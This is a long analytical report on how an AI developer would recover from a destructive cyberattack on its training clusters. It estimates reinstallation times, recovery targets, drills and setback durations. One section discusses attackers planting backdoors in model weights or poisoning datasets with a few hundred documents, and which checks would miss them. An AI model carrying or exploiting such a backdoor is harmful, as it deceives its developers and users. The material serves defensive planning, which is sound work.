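Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 nodes, which are servers with eight GPUs each, and the imaging system can reinstall 200 nodes at a time in 45 minutes:

12,500 ÷ 200 = 62.5, so 63 batches × 45 minutes ≈ 47 hours

That is about two days. Crusoe's own times are under 20 minutes for a typical node with up-to-date firmware and about 78 minutes for one that needs every update. A team that rewrites all the firmware should plan on 78 minutes, which raises the total to 82 hours.

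Installations also fail. Crusoe's tool succeeded on 730 of 741 nodes at the first attempt, and the other 11 had hardware problems. At that rate, about 190 of the 12,500 nodes would need a technician. Akesson and Panchasara say that Crusoe's previous tool, MAAS, succeeded about 30% of the time. At that success rate per attempt, reinstalling the cluster would take more than 11 days. But they are promoting their own system, and they compare one recent deployment with the old tool's record on every type of GPU server. Imbue also used MAAS and found it generally reliable after some early trouble. A company should therefore measure the failure rate on its own machines.

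The next step is to test the nodes and the network. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that every new or repaired node must pass. One batch of nodes can run it while the next is being installed, so only the last batch's test adds to the total time. Testing the network takes longer because some faults appear only when many nodes exchange data. Imbue's test across several nodes could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a problem.

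*Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) describes how Crusoe tests the node first, then its GPUs, then the network, and finally runs real training jobs. If a node passes alone but fails with others, the network is the likely cause. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) describes a similar order for clusters of AMD chips.

A company in a hurry could reasonably skip some of these tests, since the hardware was working a week earlier. Crusoe repeats only the tests relevant to an update, but new firmware affects most of a server. *Guard* (2026) warns that even standard tests miss "grey nodes", which work but lag behind the others. One slow node can stall the whole job, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes a cluster that keeps three of its 63 nodes as spares. The same proportion of 12,500 nodes would be about 600 spares, enough to replace the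 190 that fail to install.

| Task | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the attack | 24 | Assumption |
| Restore the management network and imaging servers | 24 | Assumption |
| Set up a directory for the cluster's engineers | 48 | The earlier directory example |
| Rewrite firmware and reinstall nodes | 82 | 63 batches of 78 minutes |
| Test the last batch of nodes | 3 | Reflection's test, rounded up |
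| Test the network | 24 | Imbue's upper figure |
| Rebuild the storage | 24 | Assumption |
| Reload the checkpoint and filtered dataset | 3 | 114 terabytes at 100 gigabits a second |
| Date the intrusion and check the restore point | 96 | Assumption |
| Restart the run and reach full speed | 1 | Reflection's typical restart |

Four chains of tasks have to finish before the run is back at full speed:

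| Chain | Sum | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 24 + 24 + 82 + 3 + 24 + 1 | 158 |
| Restore point | 24 + 96 + 1 | 121 |
| Data | 24 + 24 + 24 + 3 + 1 | 76 |
| Logins | 24 + 48 + 1 | 73 |

The run is therefore back after 158 hours, or 6.6 days. The simple estimate's two days of reinstallation are less than a third of that.

### Which investment shortens it

Only a faster machine chain brings the run back sooner, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

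| Change | Run is back at hour | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 0 |
| Directory in 24 hours instead of 48 | 158 | 0 |
| A link to the vault that is ten times faster | 158 | 0 |
| Investigation in 48 hours instead of 96 | 158 | 0 |
| Management network and imaging servers in 6 hours instead of 24 | 140 | 18 |
| 1,000 nodes at a time instead of 200 | 121 | 37 |
| 1,000 nodes at a time and a 48-hour investigation | 93 | 65 |

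Reinstalling 1,000 nodes at a time cuts that step from 82 hours to 17, but the run restarts only 37 hours sooner because it then has to wait for the investigation. Those 37 hours are worth about $1.5 million to the imaginary developer. If reinstalling faster takes four more imaging servers at $20,000 each and they last five years, they cost $16,000 a year. They pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above about 1% a year.

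The developer would have to test whether its systems can handle 1,000 nodes. Akesson and Panchasara say their tool's capacity grows in proportion to the number of servers running it. But Imbue ran short of bandwidth when it installed software on about 400 machines at once, and restarting many machines together could overwhelm the system that manages its network.

The developer can also save time without buying anything by resuming the run on half the cluster at hour 121, when more than half of the nodes could be reinstalled and tested. By hour 158, the run would have completed about 18 hours' worth of full-speed training. Testing the remaining nodes might disturb the run, so this works best if engineers can separate the two halves of the network.

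The length of the investigation is the least certain figure. The earlier calculation of lock periods allowed 15 days for it. If it takes that long, the training run would not resume until day 16, however fast the reinstallation, and the finished cluster would stand idle for more than nine days. Staff could use that time to continue training from the newest plausible checkpoint, on an isolated network. The company keeps that work if investigators later clear the checkpoint, and otherwise loses little more than the electricity used.

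If the vault holds only the raw files, data becomes the bottleneck, because transferring and filtering them takes 19 days. Faster storage would not help. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* can already write 250 gigabytes a second, 20 times what a 100-gigabit link delivers.

### When boards need replacing

If an attacker destroys the firmware on a server's main board, the server's management controller may stop responding, and a technician may have to replace the board. Imbue's servers weighed 200 pounds, and reseating a GPU meant sliding the server out of its rack and removing the cables in the way. If two technicians need two hours to replace a board, and 20 pairs are working at all hours, they can replace 240 boards a day, starting at hour 48.

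| Nodes that need a board | Replacement work | Full cluster is back after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (125) | 13 hours | 6.6 days |
| 10% (1,250) | 5.2 days | 8.4 days |
| All 12,500 | 52 days | 55 days |

These figures assume that the boards are already in the building. If the supplier needs six weeks to deliver them, the 10% case takes about 50 days. The company should not wait that long to resume training, because 90% of its nodes are ready after 6.6 days. Running without the other 10% until they return loses the equivalent of about four and a half days of full-speed training.

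A new board also comes with a new network address and a factory password. According to *Before first boot* (Akesson, Zhang and Cruz-Albrecht, 2026), Crusoe can't install a server until its inventory lists the machine, staff have uploaded the controller's password and the cables have passed a check. Entering the addresses and passwords by hand for 1,250 boards, at ten minutes each, would take 208 hours, so the supplier should send them in a file.

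Damage to the firmware could therefore turn a one-week recovery into a two-month one, so it is worth paying to prevent. A buyer can ask for servers that keep a second, write-protected copy of their firmware. It can also keep spare boards for 1% or 2% of its nodes and agree on delivery times for more.

### Choosing a copy the intruder has not altered

The first check is to compare the checkpoint's hash with the one the training program recorded when it saved the file. A separate system should sign the manifest that lists these hashes. *Caleta* (2026), a report on a tool for running models locally, notes that this comparison is only as secure as the source of the expected hash. If the intruder could rewrite and re-sign the manifest, a match doesn't show that the checkpoint is unaltered. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that signs a record of each training job's data, settings and results,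 and suggests that companies could keep their signing keys in dedicated hardware. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering dataset hashes in an append-only log before training starts.

Staff should make this comparison before they open the file, because some model formats can run hidden code as they load. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool that checks the hash and the installed software versions before loading the file. The versions matter because a rebuilt cluster may have newer software, which can make an unaltered model behave differently.

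Hashes can't detect tampering that happened before the weights were saved. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed reference to check them against.

The second check is to compare the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, with the value in the original log. Banerjee and Aarne expect crude damage, such as random noise added to the weights, to raise the loss sharply. Staff need a copy of the log stored outside the cluster, since an intruder could edit the one inside.

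Staff can also replay part of the training run from an older, trusted checkpoint, using the same data in the same order, and check whether the loss follows the same path. Rounding differences will prevent an exact match, so for now the comparison has to be statistical. Reflection's engineers made a similar comparison when they moved work between clusters. They collected the difference in loss at each step and tested whether the differences averaged zero. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making training repeatable.

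Replaying one hour of training from each of the last 14 days takes 14 hours on the full cluster, which costs the imaginary developer about $580,000 if the run has to wait. Replaying the whole period since the intruder arrived would cost more and would be pointless as a check, because it would itself produce a clean model.

Finally, staff can rerun evaluations whose scores they recorded before the attack. These may show that the model has lost a skill or refuses fewer dangerous requests. They are much less useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that tests of a model's outputs are unlikely to find one. Examining the model's internal workings often does better, but it takes a lot of resources and can also fail.

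| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash against a signed manifest | Changes to the file after signing | Tampering before the save |
| Loss against the original log | Crude damage, or the wrong model | A backdoor that leaves ordinary text unaffected |
| Replayed training | Altered code or data in that stretch | Tampering at other times |
| Recorded evaluations | Lost skills and weakened refusals | Behaviour that needs a secret trigger |

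The dataset needs a complete check too. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If an intruder put all 250 in one file, a spot check of 1% of the files would have a 99% chance of missing them. Staff can instead hash every file as it arrives from the vault and compare the hash with a manifest from before the intrusion. This won't find poisoned documents that were already in the dataset when staff made the manifest.

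No combination of these checks can prove that a model is clean, so the company has to decide how far back to go. Suppose the last copy from before the intruder arrived is 15 days older than the newest one. Going back to it would cost the imaginary developer $15 million. If releasing a tampered model would cost $1 billion, the developer should go back when the chance that the newest copy contains tampering the checks missed is more than 1.5%.

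Records of whether the intruder ever reached the training systems are better evidence about a possible backdoor in the model than guesses about motive. The wipe is some evidence against a backdoor, because an attacker who had planted one would want the company to keep using the model, and a wipe makes staff examine everything. But an attacker might also wipe a cluster to hide earlier tampering.

### Setting a target for each service

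NIST's general *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) recommends planning recovery in advance, writing step-by-step playbooks, testing them and improving them after each event. It also suggests ways to measure the results. A company still has to decide how many hours each service can be down.

Finance has the strictest rules. International standards for payment and clearing systems call for critical computer systems to resume within two hours of a disruption and for settlement to finish by the end of the day. Guidance on cyberattacks adds that operators should use judgement about when to resume, since resuming too early could spread the damage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function and to restore backups on systems separate from the original ones.

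A clearing house can meet a two-hour target because it keeps a second site ready. An AI developer could do the same for the service it provides to customers, which needs only trained models and some rented GPUs. But a spare 100,000-GPU cluster would cost billions of dollars, so a two-hour target for training makes no sense.

Maersk's head of security, Andy Powell, told a conference that taking nine days to recover the directory was "not good enough" and that the target should be 24 hours, The Daily Swig reports.

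The imaginary developer might choose these targets:

| Service | Recovery time | Newest copy no older than | Result in the timed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery team's logins and messaging | 1 hour | Last change of staff | Ready in advance |
| Directory for the cluster's engineers | 24 hours | 1 day | 72 hours |
| Customer service, with its safety filters | 48 hours | Latest release | Not timed |
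| Training run | 5 days | 1 hour | 6.6 days |
| Office laptops | 14 days | 1 day | Not timed |

The directory misses its target by two days. This doesn't delay the training run, which is waiting for machines, but it would delay the customer service if that service's engineers need the same directory. The developer therefore has a good reason to speed up the directory's recovery, even though doing so saved no time in the earlier comparison. To meet the five-day target for training, the developer has to reinstall more nodes at once and shorten the investigation slightly, because the restore-point chain takes 121 hours, one hour over the target.

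AI developers publish much more about recovering from faults than from attacks. Reflection reports that a training run on 6,144 GPUs restarted 103 times in about three weeks. The median restart reached its first training step in 9.7 minutes, but returning to full speed typically took about an hour in total. Reflection also sets an expected restart time for each stage of training and alerts its on-call engineers if a failed job takes longer. These limits work as time targets for recovering from faults, although the company doesn't publish them.

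No frontier developer appears to have published a target for restoring a training cluster after a destructive attack. Some may have private targets, perhaps to avoid helping an attacker. But an attacker would learn very little from a figure such as "seven days, tested in June", and customers and investors could use it.

### Tests that count as evidence

A written plan or tabletop discussion can reveal missing phone numbers, but not how long a restoration takes. Three practical tests provide much better evidence of restoration time.

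The first test is a timed restore from the vault. Somebody outside the recovery team picks a checkpoint at random and starts a clock. The team has to get the approvals, copy the checkpoint to clean machines, check its hash and load it with the software stored beside it. The clock stops when the model completes a training step. In a restart that Reflection measured, restoring the checkpoint took only 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed step, so a test that ends when the files arrive would miss most of the wait.

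The second is a drill without the normal login system. For one day, the recovery team can't use its everyday accounts, laptops, company messaging or password manager. It must still open the vault, reach the management controllers and reinstall a full batch of 200 nodes, because a smaller batch could miss problems like Imbue's bandwidth shortage. At $2 per GPU-hour, taking 200 nodes out of service for ten hours costs $32,000.

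The third is a resumed run that matches the original loss curve. Staff restore an old checkpoint, train it on the same data as before and compare the loss at each step with the log. Suppose the differences between the two runs have a standard deviation of 0.004, and staff compare 200 steps. If the differences are independent, their average should be within about

2 × 0.004 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.0006

of zero. Neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other, so the real margin should be somewhat wider. A match is good evidence that the weights, optimizer state, tokenizer, code and data order all survived, because an error in any of them would usually disturb the curve.

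A board, an insurer or a regulator can ask for the results without understanding every detail of the cluster.

| Who should ask | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Board | How long would a total wipe stop training, and which step takes longest? | A timeline with measured durations |
| Board | Who decides whether to resume from a checkpoint that may be unsafe? | A named person and a written rule |
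| Board | What would we do if a tenth of the servers needed new boards? | A count of spares and a supply contract |
| Insurer | When did staff last restore a full checkpoint, and how long did it take? | A timed record, witnessed by an outsider |
| Insurer | Can any one account delete every copy? | A failed attempt to do so with test data |
| Insurer | Which targets did the last drill miss? | The drill report and a list of repairs |
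| Regulator | Can the company recover without its normal login system? | The record of a full-day drill |
| Regulator | How would staff detect a tampered model, and what might they miss? | Results from deliberately altered test models |
| Regulator | Will safety filters and monitoring return before the model serves customers? | A restoration order that staff have rehearsed |

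## How long a frontier developer could be set back

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. None is publicly known to have lost its clusters and checkpoints in a destructive attack, so the figures that follow are estimates. Most of these estimates depend on how many days of computing the developer would have to repeat.

The setback is the calendar time the developer takes to regain the capability it would have had without the attack. It can be much longer than the recovery time. For example, a cluster may be running again after a week while the model it was training is two months late.

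setback = W + C ÷ R + M − P

W is the number of days until a cluster works again. C is the number of arithmetic operations the developer has to repeat, and R is the number the cluster completes in a day. M is the number of days of other work, such as rewriting code, remaking data and testing the new model for safety. P is the number of days saved by doing some of these jobs at the same time.

Only work done before the attack counts towards C. If a run was half finished, the second half would have taken the same time anyway.

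### Wiped software and week-old copies

If an attacker wipes the software but an hour-old checkpoint survives, the setback is almost entirely W. W was 6.6 days in the timed example for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A developer that met its five-day target would resume slightly sooner, and one that waited for a 15-day investigation would resume on day 16.

If the newest usable copy is a week old, the developer also has to repeat a week of training, which brings the setback to about 14 days, with a range of 12 to 30. The upper figure is the 16-day recovery plus the 14 days that a cluster at half capacity needs to repeat the lost week.

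### Training the current model again

If the attacker destroys every copy of a newly trained model but the data and code survive, C is the whole training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

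Suppose each of 100,000 GPUs does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

That assumes the cluster never stops. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, training was productive 80% of the time, and at that rate the run takes 36 days. Some attempts will also fail because of a bad setting or a fault that staff notice late. The team still has the log of the first run and knows which settings worked, so adding 20%, or seven days, for failed attempts seems enough.

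After the main run, the model goes through post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions, solve tasks and refuse dangerous requests. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the 10²⁶ figure includes the computing for this stage. The figure doesn't include the time staff spend rating answers, reading test results and redoing failed steps. Allowing 21 days for this work and seven to rebuild the cluster brings the total to 71 days, or about ten weeks.

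The size of the run is the least certain input. McCandlish's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may well have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's biggest models, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger successor. On the same 100,000 GPUs, without interruptions, those runs would take 87 days and 14 months. A developer would use more chips for the second run, because Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth their cost.

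Twenty-nine days may also be too short because few developers give 100,000 GPUs to one run. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models may have trained on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, which would need 116 days for 10²⁶ operations. For a finished run, C ÷ R is the number of days the run originally took, which the developer can look up in its log.

The low estimate for this loss is 32 days, based on a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, two weeks of post-training and a five-day rebuild. The high estimate is 191 days, based on a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 45 days of post-training and a 16-day rebuild. The 90 days assumed earlier for remaking the imaginary developer's best unreleased model falls well inside that range.

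A surviving older model might save much of the work. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes Anthropic's chart of its own progress, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. If the company lost the November model but still had the September one, it would fall back about two months, and it might be able to train the September model further instead of starting from nothing. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic already continue training existing models in this way. The older model would probably have to come from the vault, though.

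### Starting again with people and machines

A worse attack would reach the vault too. The developer would still have its hardware, staff and whatever is public, but would lose all its weights, code, private data and experiment records.

Estimating how much research a developer would have to repeat requires knowing how much of its computing goes into experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI in 2024 with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they prepared to sell shares. At all three, the final training runs of released models took less than half of research computing. The rest went to trial runs at different scales, generating synthetic training data, and basic research.

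Suppose the final training run uses a quarter of the compute spent developing a model. If that run took 10²⁶ operations, the experiments before it took another 3 × 10²⁶, which would take 109 days to repeat at 80% productive time. But staff remember the most important results, and many experiments led nowhere, so they may not need to repeat everything. Repeating a third would take 36 days.

| Step | Days | Basis |
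|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the code while rebuilding the cluster | 60 | Earlier inventory estimate |
| Repeat the important experiments | 36 | A third of the lost experiments |
| Train the model | 54 | 36 days, plus half as much again for failed attempts |
| Post-training | 21 | As before |
| Total | 171 | |

The allowance for failed attempts is larger here because the team no longer has its logs. Collecting new human feedback takes 60 days and building a new filtered dataset takes 40, but other staff can do both while engineers rewrite the code, so neither adds to the total.

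The middle estimate is therefore a little under six months. The total falls to 71 days with a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, two weeks of post-training work and 30 days to rewrite the code. It rises to 436 days with a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 45 days of post-training work and 120 days of rewriting. The rewriting time is much harder to estimate than the computing time, because it depends on how well a few hundred people remember what they built.

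### Replacing destroyed hardware

Yandex is the closest real example of a company whose AI hardware came under attack. Experts cited by Kommersant estimated that replacing the damaged equipment in Yandex's three data centres would take about six months, Meduza reports. The company also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

Yandex is an imperfect guide to how long an American developer could be set back. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace. An American company could order new chips legally, but it would need far more of them, and the Council's article describes data centres as expensive and labour-intensive to build.

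Epoch AI considers a lag of one or two quarters between the delivery of chips and their operation in its estimates of the world's AI computing. If a developer waited three months for delivery and another three to six for installation, it would be out of action for six to nine months. If the attack had also destroyed the buildings and electrical equipment, 18 months would be a reasonable guess.

The developer could resume much sooner by moving the run to other machines. It could rent some, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. A ready block of 100,000 GPUs would be hard to find, but the company may already have one. If final runs use only a quarter of its research computing, the machines that run its experiments have three times the computing power of the cluster it lost. Those machines would have to be in a building that survived, with a network fast enough for a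 large run. A month seems a fair lower estimate for finding them and moving the work.

Taking chips from experiments slows the research behind the next model, but by less than one might expect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula for progress in AI software:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Halving the company's computing power would slow research to 73% of its former speed (0.5^0.45), losing about 49 days of progress over six months. Losing 90% of the computing power would slow research to 35%. The exponents are assumptions, and nobody has tested the formula on a company that suddenly lost most of its chips, so the estimate for a 90% loss is less reliable than the one for a 50% loss.

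Chips already on order would also help a fast-growing company recover. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the company's stock of chips also grew fourfold a year, it would double every six months. If the company lost every chip today, it would have as many as it has now in six months. After a year it would have three times today's number instead of four, putting it two and a half months behind schedule. After two years, it would be 17 days behind.

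This assumes that the company has somewhere to install the new chips and can still pay for them. Growth may also be slower. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a company that lost everything would need nine months to return to its old size.

| Loss | Low (days) | Middle (days) | High (days) | Longest step in the middle estimate |
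|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with checkpoints safe | 5 | 7 | 16 | Reinstalling machines |
| Software and a week of training | 12 | 14 | 30 | Repeating the week |
| Current model, with data and code safe | 32 | 71 | 191 | Training |
| All digital assets | 71 | 171 | 436 | Rewriting code |
| Hardware, with the vault safe | 30 | 183 | 550 | Waiting for chips |

If the attacker destroyed the hardware and every digital asset, the setback would be 294 days. That is the sum of the two middle figures, 354 days, minus P, which is 60 because staff can spend the first 60 days of the wait rewriting code on a few rented machines.

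### A simulation of strikes on AI computing

Some strategists want long setbacks to be possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that fear of sabotage would discourage a race. The threat deters a rival only if sabotage would delay the rival's project long enough.

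A simulation published in 2026 estimated how much later the United States or China would reach a target amount of "effective" computing if some of its chips were destroyed. Effective computing counts both physical operations and the gains from better training methods. The simulation projects how many chips each country will have and how fast research on those chips will improve the methods, then removes some of the chips and calculates the delay. The runs varied the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip factories, whether the strikes continued, and whether the government gave the surviving chips to its leading developer.

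Destroying even 90% of a country's existing computing did little to delay superintelligence, because new chips soon outnumbered the lost ones. Hitting the factories that make and package chips raised the peak delay nearly tenfold, but only if the attack came years before superintelligence. Later, the country had already installed most of the chips it needed. Hitting both data centres and factories kept the delay large for longer, and destroying 90% of each month's new computing worked best. No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

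The defending government could cancel much of the damage. When it gave its leading developer 90% of the surviving computing power, and that developer used all of it for research, the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories almost disappeared. An attacked company can't count on the same treatment, because its government might give the chips to a rival that still had its models.

The simulation also assumes the country keeps building at the planned pace, but investors might not want to pay for a new data centre after losing the last one. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that within days of the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit another Russian data centre that was still under construction.

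The simulation's most important omission is the loss of anything besides computing. TheTRAINING weights, data and staff all survive the strikes, so the developer can continue as soon as it has chips. Losing the weights as well would matter most when chips are scarce. In the estimate for losing all digital assets, repeating the experiments and the training run took 90 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take 900 days, less whatever time new chips saved. A combined attack could therefore cause a longer delay than the simulation suggests, and an off-site copy of the weights would be more useful to a developer with few chips than to one with a working cluster.

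### What could shorten the setback

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six a year.

If the methods used for the lost run were six months old, the developer would need about 2.4 times less computing to repeat it, cutting training from 36 days to 15. But Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the second run could take anywhere from 36 days to five. Their result depends on how much capability a model gains from extra computing alone, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families gave factors of four and five, and the third gave 20.

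Retraining with a better method would get the company back to the lost model's level sooner, but a new method can fail in new ways, and a team in a hurry might prefer the settings it knows. The company would also have used the better method for its next model anyway, and the chips it uses to replace the lost model aren't available for the next one.

A developer could also move chips from serving customers to training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. If serving takes a third, research takes the rest and the training cluster is a quarter of the research share, the serving machines have twice the cluster's computing power. Moving all of them to training would cut a 36-day run to 12 days.

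*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. That is about $178 million a day, so 12 days without customers would cost $2.1 billion in lost sales, or $89 million for each day saved. Pausing experiments frees more computing and loses no sales, so a sensible company would do that first. Either way, chips in distant buildings may not be able to work together on one run, and serving machines may be of a different type.

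Staff knowledge helps most when the records are gone. A team that remembers its final design can skip the months it spent rejecting alternatives, if the people who made those decisions still work there. The attack might drive some of them away, especially if it leaves them with nothing to work on for six months.

AI can now do part of the rebuilding. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If AI halved the time needed to rewrite the code, a developer that had lost everything would recover 30 days sooner. But the developer would have lost its own models too, so it would have to rent a competitor's or use an open-weight model. A company that keeps its code secret may hesitate to show it to a competitor's model, though it would have less code left to protect after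 a total loss.

### What could lengthen it

Losing those models would slow the research as well as the rebuilding. If a company lost a quarter of its effective labour and could not replace it, progress would fall to 0.75^0.55, or 85%, of its former speed under Tadepalli's formula.

The real effect might be larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to Tadepalli, METR credited AI with 80% of the past year's acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research computing as AI made its staff more productive, and the extra computing also sped up the work. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Losing the models would undo most of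 a year's gain in speed if METR is right, but if Tadepalli is right, the company would keep more than half of that gain as long as its chips survived.

Missing experiment records could make the setback longer than the middle estimate, which assumes that staff need to repeat only a third of the lost work. If they had to repeat all of it, the setback would grow by 72 days, to about eight months.

The delay caused by staff distrusting the company's own systems is harder to estimate. After an attack, staff may recheck tools they used to rely on, wait for a second person to approve routine changes, and lose access to machines they need. If this slowed all research by 10% for six months, the company would lose about 18 days of progress. Not all of that time would be wasted, because some of these precautions are worth keeping permanently.

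Rivals keep working during the setback. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so the best was about four and a half months ahead of the tenth. A leader that lost ten weeks would probably still be among the best ten, but one that lost six months could fall behind all of them. Customers can switch to a competitor in a day and may not come back.

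A company can keep earning revenue from its older models if it loses only its newest unreleased one. If it loses every model, it has nothing to sell for 171 days, unless it serves someone else's. At $178 million a day, Anthropic would lose about $30 billion in revenue over that time. OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $40 billion in August, according to Willison, so it would lose about $19 billion.

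The company would still have bills to pay. You's figure for Anthropic's spending on computing comes to more than $100 million a day, or about $18 billion over the same period. The company might persuade suppliers to wait or investors to cover the gap, but if it couldn't, the setback would be permanent. It should therefore get some paid service running before it retrains its best model, even if that delays the model by a few weeks.

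### The input that changes the result most

The estimate for losing the current model is a good one to test because it includes both computing and other work. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Setback (days) | Change (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 71 | |
| Rebuilding the cluster takes 16 days instead of 7 | 80 | +9 |
| Post-training work takes 45 days instead of 21 | 95 | +24 |
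| Six months of better methods | 46 | −25 |
| The run needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 158 | +87 |
| The cluster has 25,000 GPUs | 202 | +131 |
| A week-old vault copy survives | 14 | −57 |

For an outsider estimating the setback, the number of GPUs and the size of the training run matter most. Developers use more GPUs for larger runs, so guessing how many days the run lasted is safer than guessing its size and the number of GPUs separately.

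The developer can do little to shorten the run after the attack, so how much time it loses depends mostly on what copies of the work it kept beforehand. Rebuilding the cluster nine days faster saves at most nine days, while having a week-old copy of the checkpoint saves 57. If the run had used 25,000 GPUs, the same copy would have saved 188 days.

Copies of the other assets are just as useful after a total loss. If the code, experiment records, human feedback and filtered dataset survive, the setback falls from 171 days to 71, even if no model does. For the imaginary developer, those four assets take up about 106 terabytes and cost roughly $25,500 a year to store. Also saving the latest checkpoint every week cuts the setback to 14 days and costs another $3,360 a year for each copy the developer keeps.
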